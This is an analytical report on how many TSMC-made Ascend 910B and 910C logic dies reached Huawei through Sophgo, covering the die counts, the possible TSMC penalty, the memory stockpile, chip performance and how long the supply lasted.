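# How many TSMC-made Ascend dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, and how long the supply lasted

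## What did Sophgo order from TSMC, and which Huawei chips contain it?

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) made many of the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in Huawei's Ascend 910B and Ascend 910C AI processors. It made them to a design ordered by Sophgo, another Chinese company. US rules have barred Huawei from buying chips from TSMC since 2020. The two processors were Huawei's main alternatives to Nvidia's chips in 2024 and 2025. TSMC stopped making the dies in October 2024, after a research firm found TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei product. Public estimates of the total range from more than two million dies to about 2.9 million. No full official count appears to be public.

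### From wafer to finished chip

A 910B starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of one circuit onto the wafer. The wafer is then cut into individual pieces called dies. TSMC is a foundry, and so is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the leading one in mainland China.

Each 910B contains one logic die, the piece that does the computing. It measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 665 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. That is large for a single logic die; the research group Epoch AI puts the practical limit at about 850 square millimetres. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the die yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to use.

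A logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and is counted in stacks. During packaging, manufacturers mount the logic die and the HBM on a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring to make one finished chip. Some chips fail at this step too, and the packaging yield is the share that work afterwards. Most 910B models carry four HBM stacks and the 910B4 carries two, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The 910C joins two 910B-type logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. Because packaging is a separate step, a company can store finished dies and package them months later. Analysts call Huawei's store of TSMC-made dies a die bank.

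TSMC made nearly three million "chips" to Sophgo's design, according to *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, an April 2025 Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. "Chip" can mean either a bare die or a finished package. Here it means a die, and each 910C contains two.

### From the 2020 cut-off to Sophgo's blacklisting

TSMC used to supply Huawei openly. It made the logic dies for the original Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre-class chip that Huawei released in 2019 (the figure names a generation of manufacturing technology). The US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019. A year later it blocked Huawei from getting semiconductors that foreign companies make with US technology or software (Lim 2024, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’*). TSMC's equipment includes such technology, so the rule applied to its factories in Taiwan.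 TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei after September 15, 2020. According to CSET, the 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022.

Micree Zhan, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, set up Sophgo in April 2019. According to Asia Times, its business is general-purpose processors and chips that speed up machine learning, so an order for an AI die fit its business. Taiwan's economic ministry, which did not know the customer's name at the time, called it "an old client" of TSMC from before the 2020 deadline. The dates of the individual orders are not public. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made such a chip for any company with headquarters in China, because the design was plainly for AI and the risk of diversion to Huawei was high.

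TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes products apart to identify who made their components, opened a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training AI models, and found a TSMC-made die in its Ascend 910B. Asia Times dates the firm's report to October 9, 2024. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing it, according to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024). A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC established on October 11 that chips for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. TSMC halted shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities, AFP reported in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

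The public learned of this in stages. On October 17, 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the US Commerce Department was asking TSMC about work for Huawei. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the teardown on October 22. On October 26 Reuters named the customer as Sophgo, citing two people familiar with the matter who said it had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B. Daily Sabah carried that report as *TSMC halted shipments to China firm over Huawei chip link* (2024). In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any 7-nanometre-class or more advanced chips that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List, where Huawei was already listed. Its investigation of TSMC was still open that April, when Reuters reported that a penalty of $1 billion or more was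 possible.

### What the companies say

Sophgo said in a statement on October 27, 2024 that it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had complied with all US export laws. It said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. Bitmain called reports of its own involvement "false and baseless".

Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not produced any chips via TSMC since the US changed its rules in 2020, and that "Huawei has never launched the 910B chip." The second claim is true in the narrow sense that Huawei never held a launch event, but the chip was on the market. Bloomberg noted that the Chinese company iFlytek had unveiled a server with it in August 2023 and that Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 units that year.

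TSMC said that it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020", that it had itself approached the Commerce Department, and that it knew of no investigation into its conduct. By April 2025 it was saying that it was cooperating with the department. The statement about September 2020 is compatible with the teardown because the buyer on paper was Sophgo, and the statement covers only whom TSMC dealt with, not where the dies went.

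Sophgo's denial is much harder to reconcile with the other evidence. If Reuters's two sources are right, the design it ordered matched a Huawei processor, and it is difficult to see what use Sophgo itself would have had for that design. Still, Reuters could not determine how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, and no contract or shipping record has become public. The closest description comes from unnamed industry sources in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), who say a third party orders the chips and has them shipped to China, where they are split and packaged into AI processors. Bloomberg's October 2025 report describes Sophgo as an intermediary that did not tell TSMC it would resell the dies.

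### Which Ascend the dies belong to

Analysts' arguments about Huawei's stockpile all depend on the dies fitting the 910B and the 910C. If the dies were instead copies of the 2019 design, Huawei would have parts for an obsolete product, and the size of the stock would be a poor guide to how many modern chips it could build.

Before the teardown, the usual view was that SMIC made the 910B. CSET described it as a chip made in mainland China, probably with SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Its researchers used technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products, along with press reports, but did not open a chip. They saw that the 910B had only 20 to 25 active computing cores, while the original had 30 to 32, and thought this probably reflected SMIC's poor yields or scarce capacity. That was a reasonable guess, but a company can cut the number of cores for other reasons, and researchers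 can't identify a foundry from documents of this kind.

In March 2025, Anton Shilov defended the older view in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. He was disputing a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which government officials said TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies. Shilov accepted that TSMC had made dies for Huawei's intermediaries in 2023 and 2024, but argued that they were for the original Ascend 910. He said Huawei had redesigned the die for SMIC after the US restrictions, so neither the 910B nor the 910C had anything to do with TSMC. He also said the 910C contained only one compute die.

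The die sizes are strong evidence against Shilov's March claim. He had himself reported that the original 910's logic die measures 456 square millimetres and the 910B's 665, so a laboratory would be unlikely to confuse them. TechInsights was also familiar with both chips. Its *Featured Report Analysis* lists a July 2024 analysis of an original 910 from the older Atlas 300T card, some months before the 910B report on the Atlas 300T A2. In October 2024, Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* said TechInsights had found that TSMC, not SMIC, made the chip. He gave no reason in March for changing his mind.

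Huawei's product names may have contributed to the confusion. The first generation includes a model named "Ascend 910 B", with a space, which is a different product from the second-generation 910B.

The best evidence on the number of dies in a 910C comes from Huawei itself. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describes the processor in Huawei's 384-chip computing system as a package with two identical compute dies and eight memory stacks. The paper calls the processor the "Ascend 910", but the chip research firm SemiAnalysis identifies the system as a set of 384 910Cs. Shilov's description of the 910C as a single die may go back to an earlier plan. CSET found that documents for the top 910C model first listed 50 cores, twice the 910B's maximum of 25, and in later versions only 24. A reader of the later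 documents could easily have concluded that the 910C was a 910B under another name.

Zuo and colleagues do not say which foundry made the dies. The evidence for that is again physical. In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They did not give the number of chips or name any other laboratory, so outsiders cannot check the statement. Later analyses support part of it. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had opened multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the dies. One sample had Samsung memory and another had SK Hynix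 memory, so the samples were not all duplicates from one batch of parts.

TSMC had every reason to dispute this finding, but it said that the 910C appeared to contain the die TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and nothing made later or with better technology (quoted in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*). TechInsights had found that die in a 910B. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also treat the TSMC dies as usable in either product in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. On the evidence now public, Shilov's objection fails, and the stockpile consists of dies that Huawei can use singly in a 910B or in pairs in a 910C.

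### How far a few samples reach

TSMC did not necessarily make the dies in every 910B and 910C. An analyst can identify who made a die by examining it under a microscope, but a handful of samples only loosely constrains how many others like it exist. If SMIC had supplied the dies for three quarters of all 910Cs, two chips picked at random would still both contain TSMC dies about one time in sixteen. If ten randomly picked chips all contained TSMC dies, an SMIC share much above a quarter would be unlikely, but nobody has published a count like that.

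The samples were also not random, because laboratories test whatever chips they can obtain. The 910C entered mass shipment only in 2025, so the chips TechInsights had by August of that year came from early production, when Huawei would be expected to draw on its TSMC stock while SMIC was still increasing output. In its April analysis, SemiAnalysis attributes "the vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs, but not all, to TSMC, and its September 2025 production figures include dies from both foundries. So CSET's description of the 910B as a Chinese-made chip may be right for some units.

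As of late 2026, no public teardown appears to have found an SMIC-made logic die in a 910B or 910C. Laboratories can recognise SMIC's work. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies SMIC as the maker of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, and SemiAnalysis's first teardown image from its new laboratory, released in June 2026, shows the Pro version of that chip. The lack of such a finding for the Ascends is weak evidence that SMIC's share was small, because so few have been opened in public and most of those were probably early ones. The evidence for SMIC's part in the 910B and 910C therefore comes from production models and industry sources, not from physical examination of the dies, as it does for TSMC.

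## How many dies did Huawei get?

Huawei probably got between two and three million dies. Three estimates appeared within six weeks in the spring of 2025: more than two million, nearly three million and 2.9 million. None came with a published method, and they are probably not independent. The best available check is to compare them with how much Sophgo paid TSMC, but the public figure for that payment may come from a news report about a possible fine.

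### Three estimates from the spring of 2025

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, the Washington think tank whose account Shilov disputed, published the first figure on March 7, 2025. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he wrote that "government officials" had told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies, and that Huawei now had all of them. He didn't name the officials or their country. They could be Taiwanese or American, since he cites an unnamed Taiwanese official who had spoken to the New York Times just before this, and former US officials elsewhere. He wrote "if true" before working out what Huawei could build with that many dies, but he seems to have believed the figure, because he later wrote that Huawei "likely has" them. He described the buyers as Huawei "shell companies" and did not single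 out Sophgo.

Four days later Lennart Heim, the RAND researcher, put the number at close to three million. His estimate reached a much wider audience on April 8 through a Reuters report, which also ran in the South China Morning Post as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. According to the report, TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips to Sophgo's design "in recent years", and Huawei had probably received them. Reuters had two anonymous sources for the investigation of TSMC and for the match between the Sophgo and Huawei chips, but it attributed the count to Heim alone and did not explain how he arrived at it.

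The third estimate comes from an April 16 SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues, who wrote that TSMC had provided 2.9 million dies and that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. They gave no derivation for either number.

### How independent the estimates are

At the end of the CSIS paper, Allen thanks Heim, among others, for feedback on earlier drafts. Heim had therefore probably seen the two million figure before publication, yet he gave a higher one within days, which suggests he had other information or counted differently. The two estimates still may not be independent, since both men could have spoken to some of the same officials.

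Heim's "nearly three million" and SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million are close enough to be the same number. SemiAnalysis published eight days after Reuters, so its figure could be a more precise version of Heim's. Heim could equally have got his from SemiAnalysis before it published, or both figures could come from one official or industry source. Their agreement doesn't confirm either figure unless the two were reached independently.

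Later sources that repeat these figures add no evidence, and some changed the numbers. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, repeated Allen's figure of two million dies. In the same article, IFP wrote that TSMC had facilitated production of "over three million" dies for Chinese firms, but the Reuters report it cited had the number as nearly three million. IFP also wrote that the US government had "recently learned" of the two million, a stronger claim than Allen had attributed to his unnamed officials.

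Members of Congress have relied on the same few publications. In a December 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote of "nearly three million chips produced for a Huawei shell company" and cited only Reuters (House Select Committee on China, 2025). In August 2026 he wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. He referred to "millions" of dies and $500 million of wafers, and cited only SemiAnalysis for both (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He cited no official count, although BIS is the agency most likely to have one. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote only of "potentially millions of advanced chips".

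### Made, working or delivered

Allen's "more than two million" is better read as a little over two million, which leaves a gap of up to 900,000 dies between his figure and the others. His wording is technically consistent with "nearly three million", but a person who knew of 2.9 million dies would hardly describe them that way. Allen also used two million in his own calculation, writing that it was enough for 1 million 910Cs.

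Some of that gap may come from counting different things. Fewer dies work than are printed. The number delivered can also be lower, particularly here, because TSMC may still have had wafers in production when it halted shipments.

Reuters reported that TSMC "made" the chips but treated delivery as an inference, writing that they "likely ended up" with Huawei. Allen's officials said the chips were both made and delivered. His figure of a million 910Cs includes no deduction for faulty dies, though he goes on to discuss losses in packaging. Patel and colleagues wrote that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Since a 910C takes two dies, those chips would use exactly 2.9 million (800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000). Patel and colleagues either counted only working dies or made no allowance for defects.

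A count of delivered dies could also include faulty ones. TrendForce's industry sources said the chips were split in China, so TSMC may have shipped uncut wafers, which would have carried defective dies along with good ones. An official working from shipping records might then have counted both by multiplying the number of wafers by the number of dies on each. If, for example, TSMC made 2.9 million dies and 70 percent of them worked, Huawei would have had 2.03 million good dies, and both "nearly three million made" and "more than two million" would be right. This explanation would reconcile Allen with Heim, but there is no public evidence for it, and it would mean that SemiAnalysis was wrong to treat all 2.9 million as usable.

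The estimates may also differ in which buyers they cover. Heim's figure is for chips matching Sophgo's design, while Allen's covers shell companies generally. Patel and colleagues mention a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company in April 2025, but say they could not verify it. In an August 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar writes that TSMC "has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns", but gives no names or quantities. If any of those firms passed dies to Huawei, the true total would be higher than a count of Sophgo's orders.

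### The possible penalty and the $500 million

The figure of $1 billion or more comes from two anonymous Reuters sources, who said it was based on export rules that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions.

If that is the rule, a penalty of $1 billion requires at least $500 million in sales. The sales could have been larger, because the department can ask for less than the maximum. The German company Bosch, for instance, agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei, or half their value (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). If TSMC's $1 billion were also half the value of its sales, Sophgo's orders would have been worth $2 billion, enough to buy several times as many wafers as any of the die counts requires. Reuters's sources were more likely describing a penalty close to the maximum, which implies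 sales of roughly $500 million.

SemiAnalysis also puts Huawei's spending on the wafers at $500 million, though it may not have learned the figure separately. Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and that this was "only 2x what they profited". But the $500 million Huawei spent would be TSMC's revenue from the orders, not its profit. Reuters had reported the same factor of two eight days earlier, as the legal maximum. The simplest explanation is that Patel and colleagues got $500 million by halving the $1 billion.

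They may still have got the order value from industry contacts. If the orders were worth $500 million, officials doubling that amount would also have arrived at $1 billion, so the match is to be expected either way. Until someone produces an order or an invoice, the $500 million and the $1 billion are best treated as one piece of evidence.

TSMC does not appear to have paid any fine. Reuters reported only that TSMC "could" face a penalty. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined", which was wrong at the time, and IFP wrote that a $1 billion fine "is being assessed", which also overstated how far the matter had progressed. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but its source was the same Reuters report.

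In TSMC's own disclosures, the matter is unresolved. TSMC said in its *2024 Annual Report* that it had reported the matter to the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 and had been cooperating with their requests for information since then. It repeated this almost word for word in its annual report for 2025. The passage doesn't give the number of chips or mention a penalty or settlement in this case. In August 2026 Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential", and no settlement appears to have become public since. The eventual sum could be large. Penalties for export violations are rising, and pending legislation could raise them further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026.

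### What $500 million of wafers would contain

If the $500 million is roughly right, it can serve as a check on the die counts. The arithmetic below is new and does not come from any of the published estimates:

working dies = (order value ÷ price per wafer) × dies per wafer × die yield

The number of dies per wafer is the most certain of these inputs. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 106 dies of 665 square millimetres with no waste. Rectangular dies cannot fill a circular wafer, so a standard correction for the edge removes about 26. That leaves 80, which is also CSIS's figure.

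The price is the weakest input. TSMC negotiates its prices with each customer and does not publish them, so the prices in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the price.

| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Dies printed | Yield needed for 2 million working dies | Yield needed for 2.9 million working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 5.0 million | 40% | 58% |
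| $10,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 million | 50% | 73% |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 3.3 million | 60% | 87% |
| $14,000 | 35,700 | 2.9 million | 70% | over 100% |

A full three million working dies would take a yield of 75 percent at $10,000 per wafer and 90 percent at $12,000.

CSIS gives a yield of 41.5 percent for Nvidia's processors when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, which is a useful starting point but too low for the Ascend die. At $10,000 per wafer, that yield would give Sophgo 1.66 million working dies, fewer than any of the estimates. The Ascend die's yield should be higher for three reasons.

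The first is size. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2020, the A100, measures 826 square millimetres. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield of a 665-square-millimetre die is 0.415 raised to the power 665/826, or about 49 percent. (The same formula gives about 92 percent for a die a tenth of the A100's size, which is roughly the size of Apple's A12 phone processor. CSIS puts the A12's yield at over 90 percent.) At $10,000 per wafer, a 49 percent yield gives just under two million dies.

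Yield also rises over time as manufacturers gain experience with a process and reduce defects. By 2023 TSMC had been making 7-nanometre-class chips for at least four years. If it had halved defects per square centimetre since 2020, the yield for the Ascend die would be about 70 percent, and $500 million would buy 2.8 million working dies at the same wafer price.

The 41.5 percent figure is the share of dies with no defects, but a die with a fault in one computing core can still be sold with that core switched off. CSIS reports that demand for such degraded chips is low in Huawei's case. Still, Huawei sells the 910B with 20 to 25 active cores, so it evidently uses some of them. This would raise the usable yield, but nobody outside the companies can estimate well by how much.

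At around $10,000 per wafer, Sophgo would have received roughly two million dies if TSMC's process had not improved since 2020, and 2.9 million if defects had fallen by a little over half. That improvement is more plausible for a process that old, which favours Heim and SemiAnalysis over a literal reading of Allen's two million.

The preference depends heavily on the wafer price. At $12,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 2.9 million defect-free dies only if defects had fallen to about a fifth of their 2020 level. Above about $13,800, it would not buy enough wafers to print 2.9 million dies, working or not. In that case, either the orders were worth more than $500 million, which is consistent with the phrase "$1 billion or more", or the 2.9 million count is too high.

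## How many Ascend chips could the dies become?

Huawei could probably have made between 750,000 and 1.2 million working 910Cs from its TSMC dies. The number depends on how many dies it received, how much high-bandwidth memory it had, and how many chips failed in packaging.

### From dies to working chips

A 910C takes two dies and eight 16 GB stacks of memory, and a standard 910B takes half as much of each. Both use four stacks per die, so a given number of dies needs the same amount of memory however Huawei divides them between the two products. If Huawei made only 910Cs, the conversion would be:

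working 910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8), × packaging yield

Allen's CSIS paper gives the simplest published case, a million 910Cs. His industry sources said that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, which would leave about 750,000 working chips. Allen doesn't subtract those losses himself, and his later remarks about a possible million-chip cluster use the full million.

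SemiAnalysis's mix of 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs would use all 2.9 million dies, leaving no allowance for packaging failures. These figures are therefore best read as the number of chips Huawei could start to package.

It is harder to estimate how many of those chips would work, because the 75 percent yield applies only to the 910C. The 910B should have a higher yield because it has five parts to attach instead of ten. If each part has the same independent chance of being attached successfully, the 910B's yield would be about 87 percent (the square root of 0.75). SemiAnalysis's mix would then give roughly 690,000 working 910Bs and 790,000 working 910Cs. These estimates are rough, since some packaging faults, such as a warped base, don't depend on the number of parts.

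Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent for both products. It also counts the memory in failed packages as lost when estimating how much Huawei had left at the end of 2025, which matters because memory was hard to replace. If Huawei tried to package 1 million 910Cs at a 75 percent yield, it would waste 500,000 dies and 2 million memory stacks, unless it could salvage some of them.

### The memory stockpile

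Huawei got most of its memory from Samsung before US controls took effect in December 2024. According to CSIS, the plan to restrict sales to China leaked to Bloomberg that August, which gave Huawei four months' warning. Allen's industry sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of its expected production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies.

SemiAnalysis gives the only detailed count of the HBM stacks that reached China. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls on December 2, 2024, and the full compliance deadline on December 31. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. They say this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which works out to eight stacks per chip, again with no packaging losses.

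Huawei's share of this memory is less clear. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled the 13 million stacks, but in September it wrote that "China" had procured them. The later wording is safer because other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It uses the same percentage for smuggled memory, where it bases the figure on Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production. Production share is a reasonable basis for dividing the stock, but it isn't evidence of how much each company bought.

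Heim thought Huawei might have memory for perhaps 1.4 million 910Cs. That would take 11.2 million stacks, between Epoch AI's assumption and SemiAnalysis's full total. It is also close to the 11.4 million stacks that SemiAnalysis attributes to Samsung directly, though the match could be a coincidence.

### Dies or memory first

SemiAnalysis's mix of chips needs 11.6 million memory stacks, 3.2 million for the 910Bs and 8.4 million for the 910Cs. If Huawei had all 13 million stacks, it would use every die and have 1.4 million stacks left over. If it had 10.4 million, it would be 1.2 million stacks short, leaving 300,000 dies without memory.

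The table extends this to the other die counts, assuming Huawei makes only 910Cs. The calculations are new and use the published estimates as inputs. The last row combines Heim's memory figure with the "approximately 3 million" dies he gives in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*.

| Usable dies | HBM stacks | Which runs out first | 910Cs started | Working at 75% yield | Working at 80% yield |
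|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 10.4 or 13 million | Dies | 1.00 million | 750,000 | 800,000 |
| 2.9 million | 13 million | Dies | 1.45 million | 1.09 million | 1.16 million |
| 2.9 million | 10.4 million | Memory | 1.30 million | 980,000 | 1.04 million |
| 3.0 million | 11.2 million | Memory | 1.40 million | 1.05 million | 1.12 million |

The number of dies affects the number of working chips more than the amount of memory does. Going from 2 million dies to 2.9 million adds at least 230,000 working chips, while cutting the memory from 13 million stacks to 10.4 million removes about 110,000. If Allen's figure of two million dies is right, Huawei had enough memory for every die under any of these estimates. Under Epoch AI's assumption, memory becomes the limit only above 2.6 million dies.

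The memory shortage could also be smaller than it looks, because some memory reached China after the controls began. The controls covered bare stacks but allowed chips that already contained them, if the chips were below a performance limit. According to Patel and colleagues, a Samsung distributor called CoAsia Electronics sold stacks to Faraday, a chip-design company, which had them packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped to China. Buyers could then detach the memory, which SemiAnalysis thinks was held on with deliberately weak solder. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped.

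Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory let Huawei keep enough of its stockpile in 2025 for about 150,000 910Cs. At an 80 percent packaging yield, that is 1.5 million stacks, enough to cover the shortfall of 1.2 million. But Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative". The estimate counts any rise in the two companies' revenue above its usual level as smuggling, and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte.

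The shortage could also be worse, because Huawei has to supply its SMIC-made dies from the same stock of memory. But Huawei had already finished some 910Bs before the rush of purchases in late 2024. If the 13 million stacks don't include the memory in those chips, fewer than 2.9 million dies still needed memory. The published figures don't show which effect is larger, so it is safest to treat the dies and the memory as roughly matched if Huawei received 2.9 million dies.

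### What the chips amount to in computing power

The usual comparison is with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Heim expected the 910C to have about 80 percent of the H100's performance on paper, and later figures are consistent with that. SemiAnalysis credits Huawei's 384-chip system with 300 petaflops, or 300 million billion operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 781 teraflops per 910C, or 79 percent of the H100's 989. Zuo and colleagues, who are Huawei engineers, report speeds both per chip and per teraflop. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1,500 trillion operations per second per chip in 8-bit arithmetic, or 76 percent of the H100's 1,979 trillion.

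The 910C is even closer to the H100 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI puts the 910C at 3.2 terabytes per second, and *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic for Ascend chips, gives 3.35 for the H100.

The lower figure of 60 percent is for inference, which means running a trained model. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes it to researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, but doesn't name a paper, the model tested or the number format. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to an article on the WeChat account AGIHunt, which put the performance at "up to" 60 percent. Later, CSIS wrote "roughly 60 percent" instead of "up to", and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* applied the number to the chip's performance in general, without mentioning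 inference.

The two percentages differ because Heim's figure compares the chips' peak computing speed, while an inference test also depends on how well the software keeps the chip busy. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Tom's Hardware, hand-tuning the low-level Ascend code could improve DeepSeek's result.

Number formats may also explain part of the gap. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the H100 handles directly and the 910C does not. To run the models on a 910C, DeepSeek has converted them to INT8, an 8-bit integer format, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The conversion takes careful work to preserve accuracy, but without it the 910C would have to use 16-bit arithmetic, where its peak speed is about 40 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak.

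Zuo and colleagues' results suggest that 60 percent was not a hardware limit. They ran DeepSeek-R1, converted to INT8, on 256 of the chips in Huawei's system. Each chip processed 5,655 tokens (word fragments) of prompt per second, compared with 6,288 for an H100 running SGLang, a widely used open-source program. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 2,172 for the H100. Both ratios are about 90 percent, higher than the chips' specifications would suggest.

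That comparison probably favors Huawei, because its engineers tuned their software for this one model and took the Nvidia results from other groups' publications, where the test conditions were not identical. DeepSeek's own software reached 2,325 tokens per second when generating text on an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The 910C reached 84 percent of that rate. Still, after tuning, the chip came much closer to its rating on paper than to 60 percent.

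Training is harder for the 910C because it requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks. Allen warned that Ascends were less attractive than the "60 percent" figure suggested when linked into large clusters. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

If each 910C has 79 percent of an H100's performance, the 750,000 working 910Cs from Allen's two million dies would equal about 590,000 H100s, and the 1.09 million from SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million dies would equal about 860,000. At DeepSeek's 60 percent, the totals fall to 450,000 and 650,000. Making some of the dies into 910Bs would not change the totals much, since each die does about the same amount of computing in either product. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million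 H100s in 2026. At that rate, Huawei's whole stock of TSMC dies equals at most about two weeks of Nvidia's output.

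## How long did the supply last?

Huawei had probably used most of its TSMC dies by the middle of 2026, though the published figures are consistent with any date from late 2025 to the end of 2026 or later. The date depends on how many Ascends Huawei made each year and how many of them contained SMIC dies instead, and outsiders know neither number. Estimates of Ascend output for 2025 alone range from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000.

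### The US government's 200,000

The lowest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently said that China could make 200,000 AI chips. At a House subcommittee hearing on June 12, 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whether this was the government's formal projection and whether it covered only Huawei. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). He warned against taking too much comfort from this, because China was catching up quickly.

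Kessler does not appear to have mentioned the TSMC dies. "Production capacity" could mean all the chips Huawei could finish, or only those it could make without foreign dies. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar described the projection as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". That is Moolenaar's paraphrase, but Lutnick had given the number to the Senate himself.

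The narrower meaning also makes the number easier to believe. To finish 200,000 910Cs, Huawei would need about 530,000 dies, allowing for packaging losses. CSIS reported in March 2025 that SMIC was making 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month and getting about 16 fully working Ascend dies from each. At that rate, 530,000 dies would take about 14 percent of SMIC's annual output, a reasonable share for a foundry that also makes Huawei's phone processors. If the 200,000 included chips with TSMC dies, Huawei would have left most of its very large stock of TSMC dies unused.

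In September 2025, Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark". The narrower meaning doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because they based their objection on SMIC's capacity as well as the TSMC stock.

### Estimates of Ascend output

SemiAnalysis has the most detailed figures. In the same September article, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. They projected that it would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These totals include chips with dies from either foundry.

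Two other estimates for 2025 are similar. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs to customers such as ByteDance and state telecom companies, according to TrendForce. The bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000 910-series chips, according to Wccftech's *Mizuho*.

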